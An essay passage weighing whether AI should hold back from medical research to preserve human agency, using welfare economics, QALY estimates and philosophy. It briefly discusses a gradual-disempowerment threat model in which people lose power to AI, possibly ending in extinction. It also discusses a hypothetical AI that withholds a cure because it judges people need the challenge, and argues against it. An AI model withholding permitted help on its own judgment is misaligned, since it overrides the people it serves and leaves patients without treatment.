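He concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the future. An *existential catastrophe*, which wipes out humanity or permanently cripples its potential, loses nearly all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

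The earlier essay already noted that speed also matters on a person-affecting view, because people alive today have to survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper works out that case in detail, so it is less of a reversal than it may seem.

Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, rejects the argument from future generations when it comes to AI. He reasons that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave Earth without intelligent life for good, whereas an AI that did so could go on to build a civilization and settle the galaxies itself. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, terrible for the eight billion people alive but not a loss on an astronomical scale. He also doubts that anyone can predict how a delay would affect the world over billions of years, since experts disagree about the effects of housing policy over twenty.

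His first point weakens Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. The point depends on the AI's civilization being about as valuable as ours would have been, and nobody knows whether its members would have any experiences. Even if there were a 50% chance that this civilization's future would be worthless, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 5 million years. His second point is stronger, because Bostrom's argument works only if the delay has a lasting effect on the risk, and a delay might only postpone the same danger.

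Barnett prefers to weigh the deaths of people alive now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, since nearly a billion people might die whom AI could have saved. That number is too high, because at today's rate about 600 million people die in a decade from all causes. The ten-year delay is also a closer call than he implies. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk by one percentage point would prevent 82 million expected deaths. If AI brought a decade's worth of extra medical progress, the delay would lead to about 88 million deaths that this progress would have prevented. People who died in an extinction would lose about 40 years of life each on average, probably more than most of the people who would die because of the delay, so the delay could well be worth it.

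Neither side of this dispute offers much support for a delay that gives people agency but no added safety. On Barnett's approach, the people who die during the delay get nothing in return. Bostrom's 2003 argument favors waiting only because it lowers the risk of catastrophe. A delay that doesn't lower that risk still loses 10 trillion potential lives a second, so the view that allows the longest delay for safety gives the strongest reason against delaying for agency. Counting agency among the things that make a life good doesn't help much, since Bostrom allows for flourishing and individual expression as well as happiness, and future people could have those too.

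A defender of agency could reply that people who keep doing their own science are better able to notice when AI goes wrong. On Bostrom's figures, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by just one part in a billion. But this is an argument for safety, and it works only if restraint lowers the risk. A delay could just as easily raise it by a similar amount, for instance by putting off defences against an engineered pandemic.

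The defender might say instead that if AI took over all meaningful work for good, the loss of agency would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently cripple human potential. That argument would favour restraint only if restraint changed the final outcome. If AI took over the work after five years anyway, the delay would only have postponed the loss, and people who fell ill in those years would still have gone without treatment.

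## Putting a value on people keeping the work

The break-even values so far show only how much agency would have to be worth to justify slower progress. Its actual worth is harder to estimate because it has no market price. Economists have studied how much money people give up to keep control of a decision and how much unhappier they become when they lose a job. Researchers have also surveyed workers about which tasks they would hand to AI.

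### What people pay to decide for themselves

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people bet on quiz answers. Participants looked briefly at questions from their own quiz and a partner's, and estimated each person's chance of answering correctly. They then chose whether to win $20 if they got one of their own questions right or if their partner got a different question right. Someone who puts her own chance at 50% and her partner's at 55%, but still bets on herself, gives up $1 of expected winnings to have the payoff depend on her own answer.

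If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, based on their own estimates. They did so 64.9% of the time, and on average they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected winnings. Overconfidence can't explain this premium, because the calculation already uses each person's own estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens and colleagues (2012) put the average at $0.62 to $1.19 and reported that the most common premium was zero. Participants who saw the quiz questions but made no estimates bet on themselves more often. Owens and colleagues suspect that people bet on themselves less when they can see exactly what control costs them, though overconfidence may also have contributed to this difference.

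*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a less direct method. One participant could either run a risky project or hand it to a second person. Whoever ran it chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The first participant named the lowest effort from the second person at which they would hand over the project, so at that level they should have been indifferent between keeping it and handing it over. Later the economists presented both options as plain lotteries, without saying where the numbers came from, and asked participants what each was worth. If someone valued the lottery from running the project at 140 points and the lottery from handing it over at 160, having the decision must have been worth 20 points to them, because the two options had seemed equally good in the game.

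Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) report in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* that the Swiss participants' average was 27 points. They repeated the experiment in France and Japan and found premiums of 13% to 25%, or about €0.50 to €1 per decision. The premium remained when a computer program replaced the second person. The researchers conclude that people want to carry out their own decisions, and that power over others and freedom from interference matter little. But the program picked its effort at random, so the result is a poor guide to how people feel about a machine that does the job better than they do.

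A newer experiment found a smaller premium. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, found two lotteries that each participant liked equally, then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them instead of letting a stranger choose. The average among 1,422 people was 5% of the lotteries' expected value. About 54% would pay to choose, 27% would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19% would pay nothing. A laboratory repeat with higher stakes gave similar results. The premium fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger, so part of it may be a dislike of other people deciding.

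People may mind less when an AI decides for them than when another person does. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports hiring and forecasting experiments in which participants kept too many decisions even after learning that someone or something else would do better, but gave them up more readily to an AI than to a person. Hüholt (2026) reports the same preference for AI in a moral decision. But many people still want a say. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and 19% preferred one that negotiated for them, although the negotiating AI produced the largest gains.

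These premiums are percentages of a few dollars, and nobody knows whether they hold for a career. Wages offer some evidence at higher stakes. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them pursue and publish their own science paid roughly a quarter less. On a salary of $100,000, that is $25,000 a year, or 0.25 QALYs a year at a common American benchmark of $100,000 per QALY. But publishing also builds a reputation that can lead to better jobs, so only part of that sum reflects the value the biologists put on agency.

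The experiments also measure something slightly different from what a researcher would lose to AI. Participants paid to keep control of their own winnings. A cancer researcher whose problem an AI has solved can still decide what to work on next, but has lost the chance to solve that problem. Participants also used their own money, whereas patients would bear most of the harm from holding AI back.

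### What people lose with their jobs

Studies of unemployment come closer to measuring the loss of a role. The Scottish Government describes extensive evidence that people who move from unemployment into work become more satisfied with their lives, even after allowing for income. *The Origins of Happiness* (Clark and colleagues, 2018) puts the difference at about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

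HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values one point of life satisfaction for one year at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000 a point, the 0.7-point difference makes a job worth about £9,100 a year beyond the pay. The Treasury chose the lower end of the range to fit its value for a QALY, about £70,000, according to its background paper. At that end, seven points of life satisfaction equal about one QALY, and 0.7 points equal about 0.1.

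A Swedish survey gives almost the same figure using a different method. Norström, Waenerlund and colleagues (2019), in *Does unemployment contribute to poorer health-related quality of life among Swedish adults?*, compared 102 unemployed people with 686 employed ones. After adjusting for age, education, earlier health and other differences, they found that the unemployed people had 0.096 fewer QALYs per year. Most of the clear difference was in anxiety and depression.

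This estimate is less certain than the agreement suggests. When Norström and colleagues left out everyone who reported any extreme problem, the difference shrank to 0.028 and was no longer statistically significant. They did not adjust for income, so some of the 0.096 may come from worry about money. The questionnaire also includes a question about trouble with "usual activities" and gives work as an example, so being unemployed may lower a person's score almost by definition. The effect also varies between people. In *Inequalities of quality of life in unemployed young adults* (2007), 35% of the unemployed felt their lives had become worse since they lost work, but 24% felt their lives had improved.

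It is also unclear how much of the loss has to do with agency. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed people in Germany who reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, yet they became markedly more satisfied with their lives, presumably because nobody expects a retired person to have a job. People who retired straight from work were on average about as satisfied afterwards as before. So a large part of the harm of unemployment seems to be shame. Researchers might escape most of that shame if AI did the work everywhere, since nobody would blame them for not doing it.

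Work has some value beyond pay and status. Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some got a simple paid job, some got the same amount of money without a job, and some got neither. The job improved mental well-being much more than the money alone did, and 66% of those who had it were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But the job left little room for initiative, so the benefit may have come from the routine or from feeling useful, and a displaced researcher could also find these in teaching or caring for patients.

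Adaptation matters here too, and the Treasury advises analysts to allow for it. Long-running surveys suggest that people adapt poorly to unemployment. Researchers who moved to other work might adapt much better. If so, 0.1 QALYs would be about right for their first year but too high for later years.

### Which tasks workers want to keep

Surveys about AI are more direct, but they record what people want without measuring what they would give up to get it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about handing 45 everyday and professional tasks to AI agents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. People who feared that automation would make a task less fulfilling were less keen to automate it. Many were happy for AI to do most of a task as long as they kept oversight or the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues also describe an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844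 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

An equal partnership may delay treatment very little. If cancer researchers wanted only to approve each step of an AI's work, patients might wait an extra few weeks rather than an extra seven years. The surveys therefore give more support to keeping people involved than to having AI hold back.

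Workers may also answer strategically, since those who fear losing their jobs have a reason to call human involvement essential. One figure about researchers' job satisfaction is best ignored. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that 82% of scientists at a materials company were less satisfied with their work after AI took over much of the inventing. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

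### Researchers' roles against one cancer treatment

As a purely illustrative comparison, suppose AI leaves research to people, and each of the world's roughly 9 million researchers gains 0.1 QALYs a year from keeping their role. The total gain is 0.9 million QALYs a year. Suppose also that this delays the cancer treatment from the earlier example by one year, and that the treatment would avert 10% of a yearly burden of some 250 million DALYs. The delay then adds 25 million DALYs, about 28 times the gain.

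The inputs are about right. UNESCO counted 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, and the number has probably grown. The cancer figure is slightly low. The 10.4 million cancer deaths in 2023, at 25 life-years each, make 260 million DALYs before counting any illness among people still alive. The 0.1 is probably generous, because it is roughly the whole loss from having no job. The 10% is an assumption about a very successful treatment.

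QALYs and DALYs are not interchangeable, partly because their health weights come from different questions. The QALY scores in the Swedish study come from asking people in Britain how good or bad it would be to live in various states of health. DALY weights come mostly from asking people which of two other people is healthier. DALY totals also tend to count more years per death than a treatment would add. If the cancer treatment gave each person it saved only 6 more years, as Covid-19 vaccines did, the loss would be about 6 million life-years instead of 25 million.

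The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result. The number of cancer researchers in the last row is a guess.

| Assumption | Gain to researchers | Loss to patients | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 million | 25 million | 28 |
| Each researcher gains 0.25 QALYs, as in Stern's wage data | 2.3 million | 25 million | 11 |
| Each researcher gains 0.03 QALYs, as in the lower Swedish estimate | 0.3 million | 25 million | 93 |
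| The treatment adds 6 years per life saved | 0.9 million | 6 million | 7 |
| AI holds back from cancer research only, for 500,000 researchers | 0.05 million | 25 million | 500 |

Even if each researcher gains 0.25 QALYs and the treatment adds only 6 years per life saved, patients lose almost three times what researchers gain. The comparison is also biased towards restraint, because it counts the benefit to every researcher but the harm from delaying only one treatment. If AI held back from all research, patients with other diseases would lose out too.

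With the original loss of 25 million, each researcher would have to gain 2.8 QALYs a year for restraint to break even. A year in perfect health is worth only one QALY, so the researchers' well-being could never be enough. Restraint could break even only if AI had little to offer. If each researcher gained 0.1 QALYs a year, their total gain would equal about 0.4% of the burden of cancer, and a sceptic who expects the benefit of AI speeding up medicine to be smaller than that could accept restraint.

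### If everyone gains from human authorship

A defender of restraint can answer that the comparison is based on the wrong group of people. Perhaps everyone gains when humans make progress themselves, much as people who never left the ground took pride in the Moon landing. Dividing the 25 million DALYs among 8.2 billion people gives a break-even value of 0.003 years, or just over one day, of healthy life per person per year.

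One day a year is an average over 8.2 billion people, including infants and adults who will never hear of the treatment. Someone who cares deeply about human achievement might gladly give up that day, but if only one person in ten cares who finds a cure, each of them would have to value human authorship at eleven days a year.

The day given up also secures human authorship of only one treatment. If AI held back from all of medicine, the loss would rise to between two and twelve days a year under the earlier middle estimate, in which a decade of extra progress arrives a year late, and to as much as six weeks a year under the high estimate. People might take more pride in human medicine if they did more of the work themselves, but probably not in proportion, since few could name the discoverer of the drug that keeps them alive.

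Nobody seems to have shown that the value is as large as one day. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, come closest to testing whether people care about other people's agency. They asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options that others would have, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. That makes a shared value more believable. But the study concerned how many options people have, and an AI that found a cure would give patients more options.

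The value would be hard to detect even if it existed. At seven points of life satisfaction per QALY, a day of healthy life a year is worth about 0.02 points on the scale from 0 to 10. People's answers vary so much that a survey would need roughly 150,000 people in each of two groups to detect such a small difference reliably. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think the value is small.

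Shared pride sometimes appears in surveys. Dolan and colleagues (2019) found that people in London became happier during the 2012 Olympic Games, compared with people in Paris and Berlin, but the effect was gone within a year. Human authorship of the cancer treatment would be worth one day of healthy life only if it made everyone on Earth about a quarter of a point more satisfied for one month of every year of delay. Only the extra pride counts, because people built the AI and many might also be proud of a cure it found.

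### Whether agency should have a price at all

Some people would reject all of these calculations. Most democracies forbid citizens to sell their votes, even at a good price, and few voters think the ban rests on a calculation. Someone who sees agency the same way, for whatever philosophical reason, will consider it irrelevant that a student gave up a dollar to bet on herself. The formula of Mitelut and colleagues can accommodate this view because it includes a penalty for lost agency.

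Economic theory can also treat keeping the work as a right that can't be traded away. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, divides rights connected with autonomy into those that people can trade at a price, those that somebody assigns, and those that institutions protect. In Perrier's model, an outcome is efficient if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The comparison holds assigned and protected rights fixed, so no amount of extra consumption can buy them. But the model takes the list of protected rights as given. If a government put researchers' roles on that list, the comparison would leave out the 25 million DALYs that patients would still lose.

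The Treasury's guidance takes a more practical approach to unpriced values. When officials can't put a credible figure on a feature that is desirable but not essential, they should draw up the plan with and without it and show decision-makers the difference in cost. For the cancer treatment, this means publishing the figure of 25 million DALYs and putting no number on agency. Decision-makers would then know what they were giving up, without having to pretend that 0.1 QALYs captures what a life in science means.

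A government that accepts the delay has not necessarily judged agency to be worth at least 25 million DALYs, though a critic may say that it has and that this approach only hides the valuation. People often follow a rule because they think it right, and accept the harm without having weighed it. For example, a judge who throws out evidence because the police broke the law may let a guilty person go free without having worked out what a fair trial is worth.

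Still, refusing to put a value on human agency does not by itself justify restraint. Many people also say that no value can be put on a human life, and under restraint patients could die waiting for cures. If neither agency nor life can be given a value, a defender of restraint needs some other reason to put the researchers' role first.

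## Testing the arguments that human agency is worth the cost

Philosophers and AI researchers have offered several reasons to leave progress to people even if AI could cure disease and end poverty sooner. Some value achievement for its own sake. Others think that people should direct their own lives, or that a society should govern its own development. Still others fear that people who stop doing the work will lose the skill and power to correct AI.

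To test these arguments on favourable terms, suppose for now that everyone does some of the research and runs the same risk of illness, so nobody gives up their health for someone else's career. On the earlier estimates, delaying medicine by one year would then shorten each person's life by between six hours and six weeks. Delaying only the cancer treatment would shorten it by just over a day. Many people would give up that much time for something they cared about.

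### Achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. Someone who finds a cure for cancer by accident has done enormous good, but the cure is not an achievement in this sense. As Hirji (2018) explains in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Bradford thinks the value of an achievement comes mainly from the effort, because overcoming difficulty exercises the will, a central human capacity. Climbing Everest is a great feat, for example, even though standing on top is worth little in itself and reaching it by helicopter would not be.

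Some people accept a high risk of death to achieve something. In recent decades, roughly one in a hundred first-time climbers on Everest died there, so one attempt shortens the life expectancy of a climber with forty years left by nearly five months. Climbers are unusual and may underestimate the danger, but their choices suggest that an achievement can be worth more than six weeks of life to the person who achieves it.

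The argument seems to support a strict form of restraint, because even partial help leaves people less to achieve. The philosopher Thomas Hurka offers a simple model in his half of *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas. Each goal a person reaches counts for one unit, plus one for every other goal reached as a means to it. A researcher who finds a cure by solving two sub-problems, each of which takes two smaller steps, scores 17. Reaching seven unconnected goals would score only 7. If an AI solves one of the sub-problems for her, including its two steps, her score falls from 17 to 9.

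A hard game could earn her the same 17, though. Hurka borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept a rule against it because the rule makes golf possible. If difficulty is what makes achievement good, researchers could find it in chess or mountaineering. Patients could also take a drug the AI found while researchers tried to rediscover it without looking at the answer.

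A defender of restraint therefore has to say that curing a disease is a better achievement because the disease matters. Hurka agrees that it is, and thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov because success at something difficult is worth more when the result is good. If people could cure every disease by pushing a button, they could still go through the motions of medicine, but they would lose the extra value of actually curing someone. John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of the paper, makes the value of achievement depend even more on an independent good. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he thinks achievement in a game has value only because something else about playing it is good, typically play itself.

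So AI could take something valuable from medical researchers, but holding it back probably wouldn't preserve that value. Hurka mentions a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing a game, since he would gladly use a machine if he had one. Now suppose he owns one but leaves it in the barn because he enjoys using a scythe. His family still eats the grain, but the harvest has become much more like a game. Researchers looking for a cure that AI could already have found would be in the same position. Hurka thinks medicine has special value because it produces goods that would not otherwise exist, but this cure would have existed sooner if the search had been left to AI.

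The value of curing people also depends on illness being bad. We admire a firefighter's rescue because fires are terrible, but we wouldn't let a house burn for another hour to make the rescue more impressive. Hurka himself accepts that a world with the button might be better on balance than one where people still need doctors.

One reply draws on Hirji, who argues against Bradford that some abilities need a real result for their full expression. One of her examples is a talented scientist who fails to find a cure because a jealous colleague contaminates her samples. The scientist has worked as hard as anyone but has not fully realized her ability. A researcher might have a similar complaint if AI always solved her problems first, and chess would not make up for it. This is a good reason to want real problems for people to work on, but a much weaker reason to choose problems that kill people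 while they wait for a solution.

### Steering one's own life

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* is about a different loss. People want their actions to affect how their lives turn out, and a powerful helper can break that connection even when it gives them very little.

Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own work, so it gives you $250. Your work made no difference to the total, even though you seem to have earned 99.975% of it yourself. If you had been someone who wouldn't work, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. Now suppose another AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do. Its gift is 4,000 times as large, but every dollar you earn adds a dollar to what you have.

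| What the AI does | You end up with, if you work | You end up with, if you don't | What your work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

Yudkowsky presents this as a debate between two imagined speakers. One objects that the AI in the second row gives you $250 and leaves, so if you stopped working then, you would have only $250. The other replies that the AI chose the sum by predicting what you would do, and would have chosen a larger one if you had been lazy. This speaker cares about the AI's whole policy, including what it would have done if you had acted differently.

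The same speaker makes an exception for curing cancer, saying that someone working on a cure would not care whether they or the AI found it, as long as someone did. The desire to steer one's own life doesn't extend to a cure, which people want for its result.

This exception fits the rest of the essay. Yudkowsky suggests that the least harmful way for a very powerful AI to help might be to give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around. People build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by praying to it. A cancer drug helps in this way, because it changes the odds for everyone who has the disease and leaves them to decide what to do with the extra years. An AI that quietly arranged your career and friendships would be much more like the one that tops you up to a million.

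A cancer researcher could object that the cure was her life's project. If AI always finds the cure first, her work no longer affects when it arrives, which puts her in the table's second row and is a real loss of self-direction. However, she still decides where to live and whom to love, and if she fell ill, the drug would protect her ability to make those choices. Assuming the same people bear the loss and receive the benefit, each person loses influence over one outcome and gains a better chance of living to influence many others.

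Self-direction can outweigh life. In many countries, doctors must respect a competent adult's decision to refuse a blood transfusion, even if the patient will die without it. But patients can only refuse a treatment that exists, so if AI holds the treatment back, someone else has made the choice for them.

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) also wants AI to leave people in charge of their lives, and she objects to working out what humans value so that a machine can carry it out. She prefers AI that helps people see options they had missed. In her example, a man feels low after a girl doesn't laugh at his jokes, and a chatbot asks him about it. Its questions help him notice a pattern in how he judges himself, but it never tells him what to do. This is a good argument for restraint in giving advice, but not for withholding a drug.

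### Self-government

A whole society can also lose control of its future to a helper. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a despot who managed everything well and asked what sort of people could develop under him. Anti-colonial leaders made the point more sharply. The newspaper that Kwame Nkrumah founded in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, carried the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity".

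The online essay *The Solved World* applies this idea to superintelligence. A slave whose master is generous and never punishes her is still a slave, because everything she has depends on his goodwill. People under the care of a perfectly kind superintelligence might be healthy and comfortable, but they would be in a similar position because they could not contest its decisions. On this view, making AI do what people want doesn't solve the problem, since the slave's master might also do what she wants.

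*The Solved World* rejects the obvious answer of letting AI handle medicine while leaving politics, relationships and creative work to people. It argues that if a superintelligence decides which parts of life to leave to humans, and how much difficulty is good for them, they are free only within limits it sets, in a world it manages.

That reply also counts against restraint by AI. An AI that could cure cancer but holds back because it thinks people need the challenge has, like the generous master, decided how they should live without asking them, and it has also withheld the cure. Concern for self-government therefore supports restraint only when people choose it and can reverse it. The essay's argument also doesn't extend to curing disease or reducing poverty, which it says remain worth pursuing.

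Whether help creates dependence also depends on the kind of help. If a country's hospitals rely on a foreign company's AI to diagnose patients, the company can raise its price or switch the system off. If the AI finds a drug and publishes the molecule, the company can't take that knowledge back. After independence, Ghana joined the international campaign against smallpox, which relied heavily on foreign vaccine and money. Few people would say this made Ghana less independent, and it no longer needed the vaccine once the disease was gone.

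A delay would serve self-government best if people used it to decide publicly how to use AI. Suppose they wanted a year to debate whether AI should work on the cancer treatment. A self-governing society might reasonably give up a day of healthy life per person for that debate. But the debate might not require a delay, because trials usually take years and people could debate how to use an AI-designed drug while doctors tested it.

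### Keeping the power to say no

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lives on oil money has less need to listen to its citizens. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, every government could be in that position. People might still vote, but their votes could carry much less power.

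People could lose their influence without any AI rebelling. A company that relied on people would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept people in charge of its army might fall behind its rivals. These problems could also make each other worse. For example, if states supported citizens who had lost their jobs to AI, those citizens would depend more on the state, which would need them less. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

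If they are right, this argument can justify a greater loss than the others can. Someone with forty years left who gives up six weeks of life loses about 0.3% of their remaining time. The delay would increase their life expectancy overall if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.3 percentage points. If they lost two to twelve days, the earlier middle estimate, a reduction of between 0.01 and 0.08 points would be enough. This would be a gain in safety as much as in agency.

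The argument is weakest where it moves from human influence in general to medical research in particular. The world's roughly 9 million researchers are about a quarter of one percent of its workers. If people have power because the economy needs their labour, reserving research for this small group would do little to preserve that power. Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, such as human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI can own, and taxes on AI revenue that help pay for human participation. They concede that such limits will often sacrifice potential value, and that people will try harder to get around a limit the more value it sacrifices. A ban on AI cures would therefore be especially hard to maintain, because dying patients and their families would have strong reasons to break it.

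Some critics doubt that people would drift into powerlessness. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. Throughout history, people who disliked a technology have organized, protested and changed how others used it. The mathematicians' response to OpenAI's results is a small recent example. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion. The mathematicians' protest did not stop AI from proving theorems, but it is too early to know which view is right.

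### Keeping the skill to check AI

A narrower worry is that people who stop practising will lose the ability to catch AI's mistakes. Doctors have studied this in colonoscopy, where they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI.

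The evidence that the doctors lost skill is weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published criticisms. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

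A later study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found them more often with AI and, after adjustment for differences between patients, returned to roughly their earlier rate when it was removed. The results make a fall as steep as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors, though a smaller one remains possible.

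The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomized trial with about a thousand high-school students. Students given a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on mathematics practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar result among 354 people working on fractions, who also became less persistent once the AI help was removed. But the kind of help matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which people practised responding with empathy and improved a great deal when an AI judged their attempts and guided them.

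Even if skills fade with disuse, people can maintain them without doing all the work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points to US rules that already require this. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, which is about 11% of a full-time job. If medical researchers needed a similar amount of practice, they could spend one morning a week working without AI on problems that have already been solved, so patients would not have to wait for the results.

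Someone would have to require that practice. Gan and Gan describe an imaginary organization whose staff check work with an automated system. With a mediocre system, people and machine together catch 86.8% of errors, and people still catch 75% when the system fails. With an excellent one, they catch 99.3% together, but the organization stops routine practice, and people alone catch only 21.5%. Ensuring that staff could always catch at least half the errors would raise the organization's costs by about 15%. These figures come from a model, but they suggest that keeping skills would mostly require extra staff time.

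Retraining people after a failure would be too slow. In one of the paper's examples, skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, so the organization has to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it needs. The same would be true of a society that hoped to rebuild its scientific expertise after something went wrong with AI.

Practice on old problems may not prepare researchers for an AI that produces science unlike anything in the textbooks. Gan and Gan accept that exercises may miss some of the variety of real work, and that organizations have to check this for each task. The best remedy may be for people to reproduce some of the AI's new results independently. This would take a lot of researchers' time, but they could do it while the resulting drugs were in trials, so it would add little delay for patients.

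### Illness and poverty also take away agency

All these arguments depend on the assumption that holding AI back protects agency. But holding AI back also leaves people ill and poor, and illness and poverty are among the main reasons people can't shape their own lives.

The economist Amartya Sen made this point in *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he judges how well people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. For Sen, poverty is a lack of capabilities as well as money, and development means removing the obstacles that stop people from living in ways they have reason to value.

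One of Sen's examples comes from his childhood in Dhaka. During riots between Hindus and Muslims in the 1940s, a Muslim labourer named Kader Mia came through the gate of Sen's home, bleeding from a knife wound. His wife had begged him not to go into a hostile area, but the family had no food, so he had gone there to look for work. He died in hospital. Mia's poverty gave him little choice about taking that risk, even though nobody had ordered him to take it.

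By this standard, restraint can take away more agency than it protects. Delaying the cancer treatment by a year takes at least 6 million life-years from patients, counting only six years for each life saved. Each lost year removes all the choices a person would have made in it. Restraint lets about 9 million researchers keep one part of their agency for one year. For restraint to break even, research would have to account for at least two-thirds of each researcher's agency, including everything they do as parents, friends and citizens. If the treatment averted 25 million DALYs instead, even all of their agency would not be enough.

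The same goes for achievement. Hirji discusses Virginia Woolf's story of Shakespeare's sister Judith, who is as gifted as her brother but has to do housework while he goes to school and then to London. Her family marries her off against her will, and in Hirji's version she writes only some mediocre sonnets. A child who keeps missing school because of malaria may lose a scientific career in a similar way. An AI that helped end malaria might therefore create more human scientists than it displaced.

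Sen's approach doesn't justify everything a helpful AI might do. He thinks that both the opportunities people have and the process by which they get them matter. He also wants people to take part in shaping their own future instead of passively receiving the benefits of clever development programmes. An AI that imposed an economic plan on Niger would be objectionable on those grounds even if the plan worked. But people need to be alive and reasonably healthy to take part in anything, so concern for participation is rarely a reason to withhold medicine.

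The counter-argument is weaker where little depends on the work, as in much of pure mathematics. It is also weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because permanent powerlessness could take away far more agency than illness does.

### Withholding help and doing harm

Some people would answer that cancer takes away people's lives and agency, and that an AI that holds back only fails to prevent it. Many moral philosophers accept this kind of distinction. Philippa Foot (1967) observed that something is wrong with us for letting people in poor countries starve, but that sending them poisoned food would be different. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, restraint might be permissible even when it leads to many deaths.

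James Rachels (1975) tried to show that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones means to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones stands by and watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Critics reply that both men have such terrible motives that we stop noticing any other difference between them. They may be right, but the example still shows that letting someone die can be very wrong when a rescue would take almost no effort or risk.

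For AI, much depends on who holds back and how. A company that never builds a model for medicine is like a doctor who chose another career. A company that locks away a cure its model has already found, so that people can find it themselves, is more like Jones, though with better motives. A government that forbids anyone to use AI against cancer goes further, like someone on a beach who holds back a swimmer going to save a drowning child. Many people who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it would count that as doing harm.

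A defender of restraint could try to use the same distinction in their favor, arguing that using AI takes work away from researchers, while holding it back leaves patients as they were. But being beaten to a discovery is not usually a wrong. Scientists often beat one another to discoveries, and few people think a laboratory should withhold a cure until its rivals catch up.

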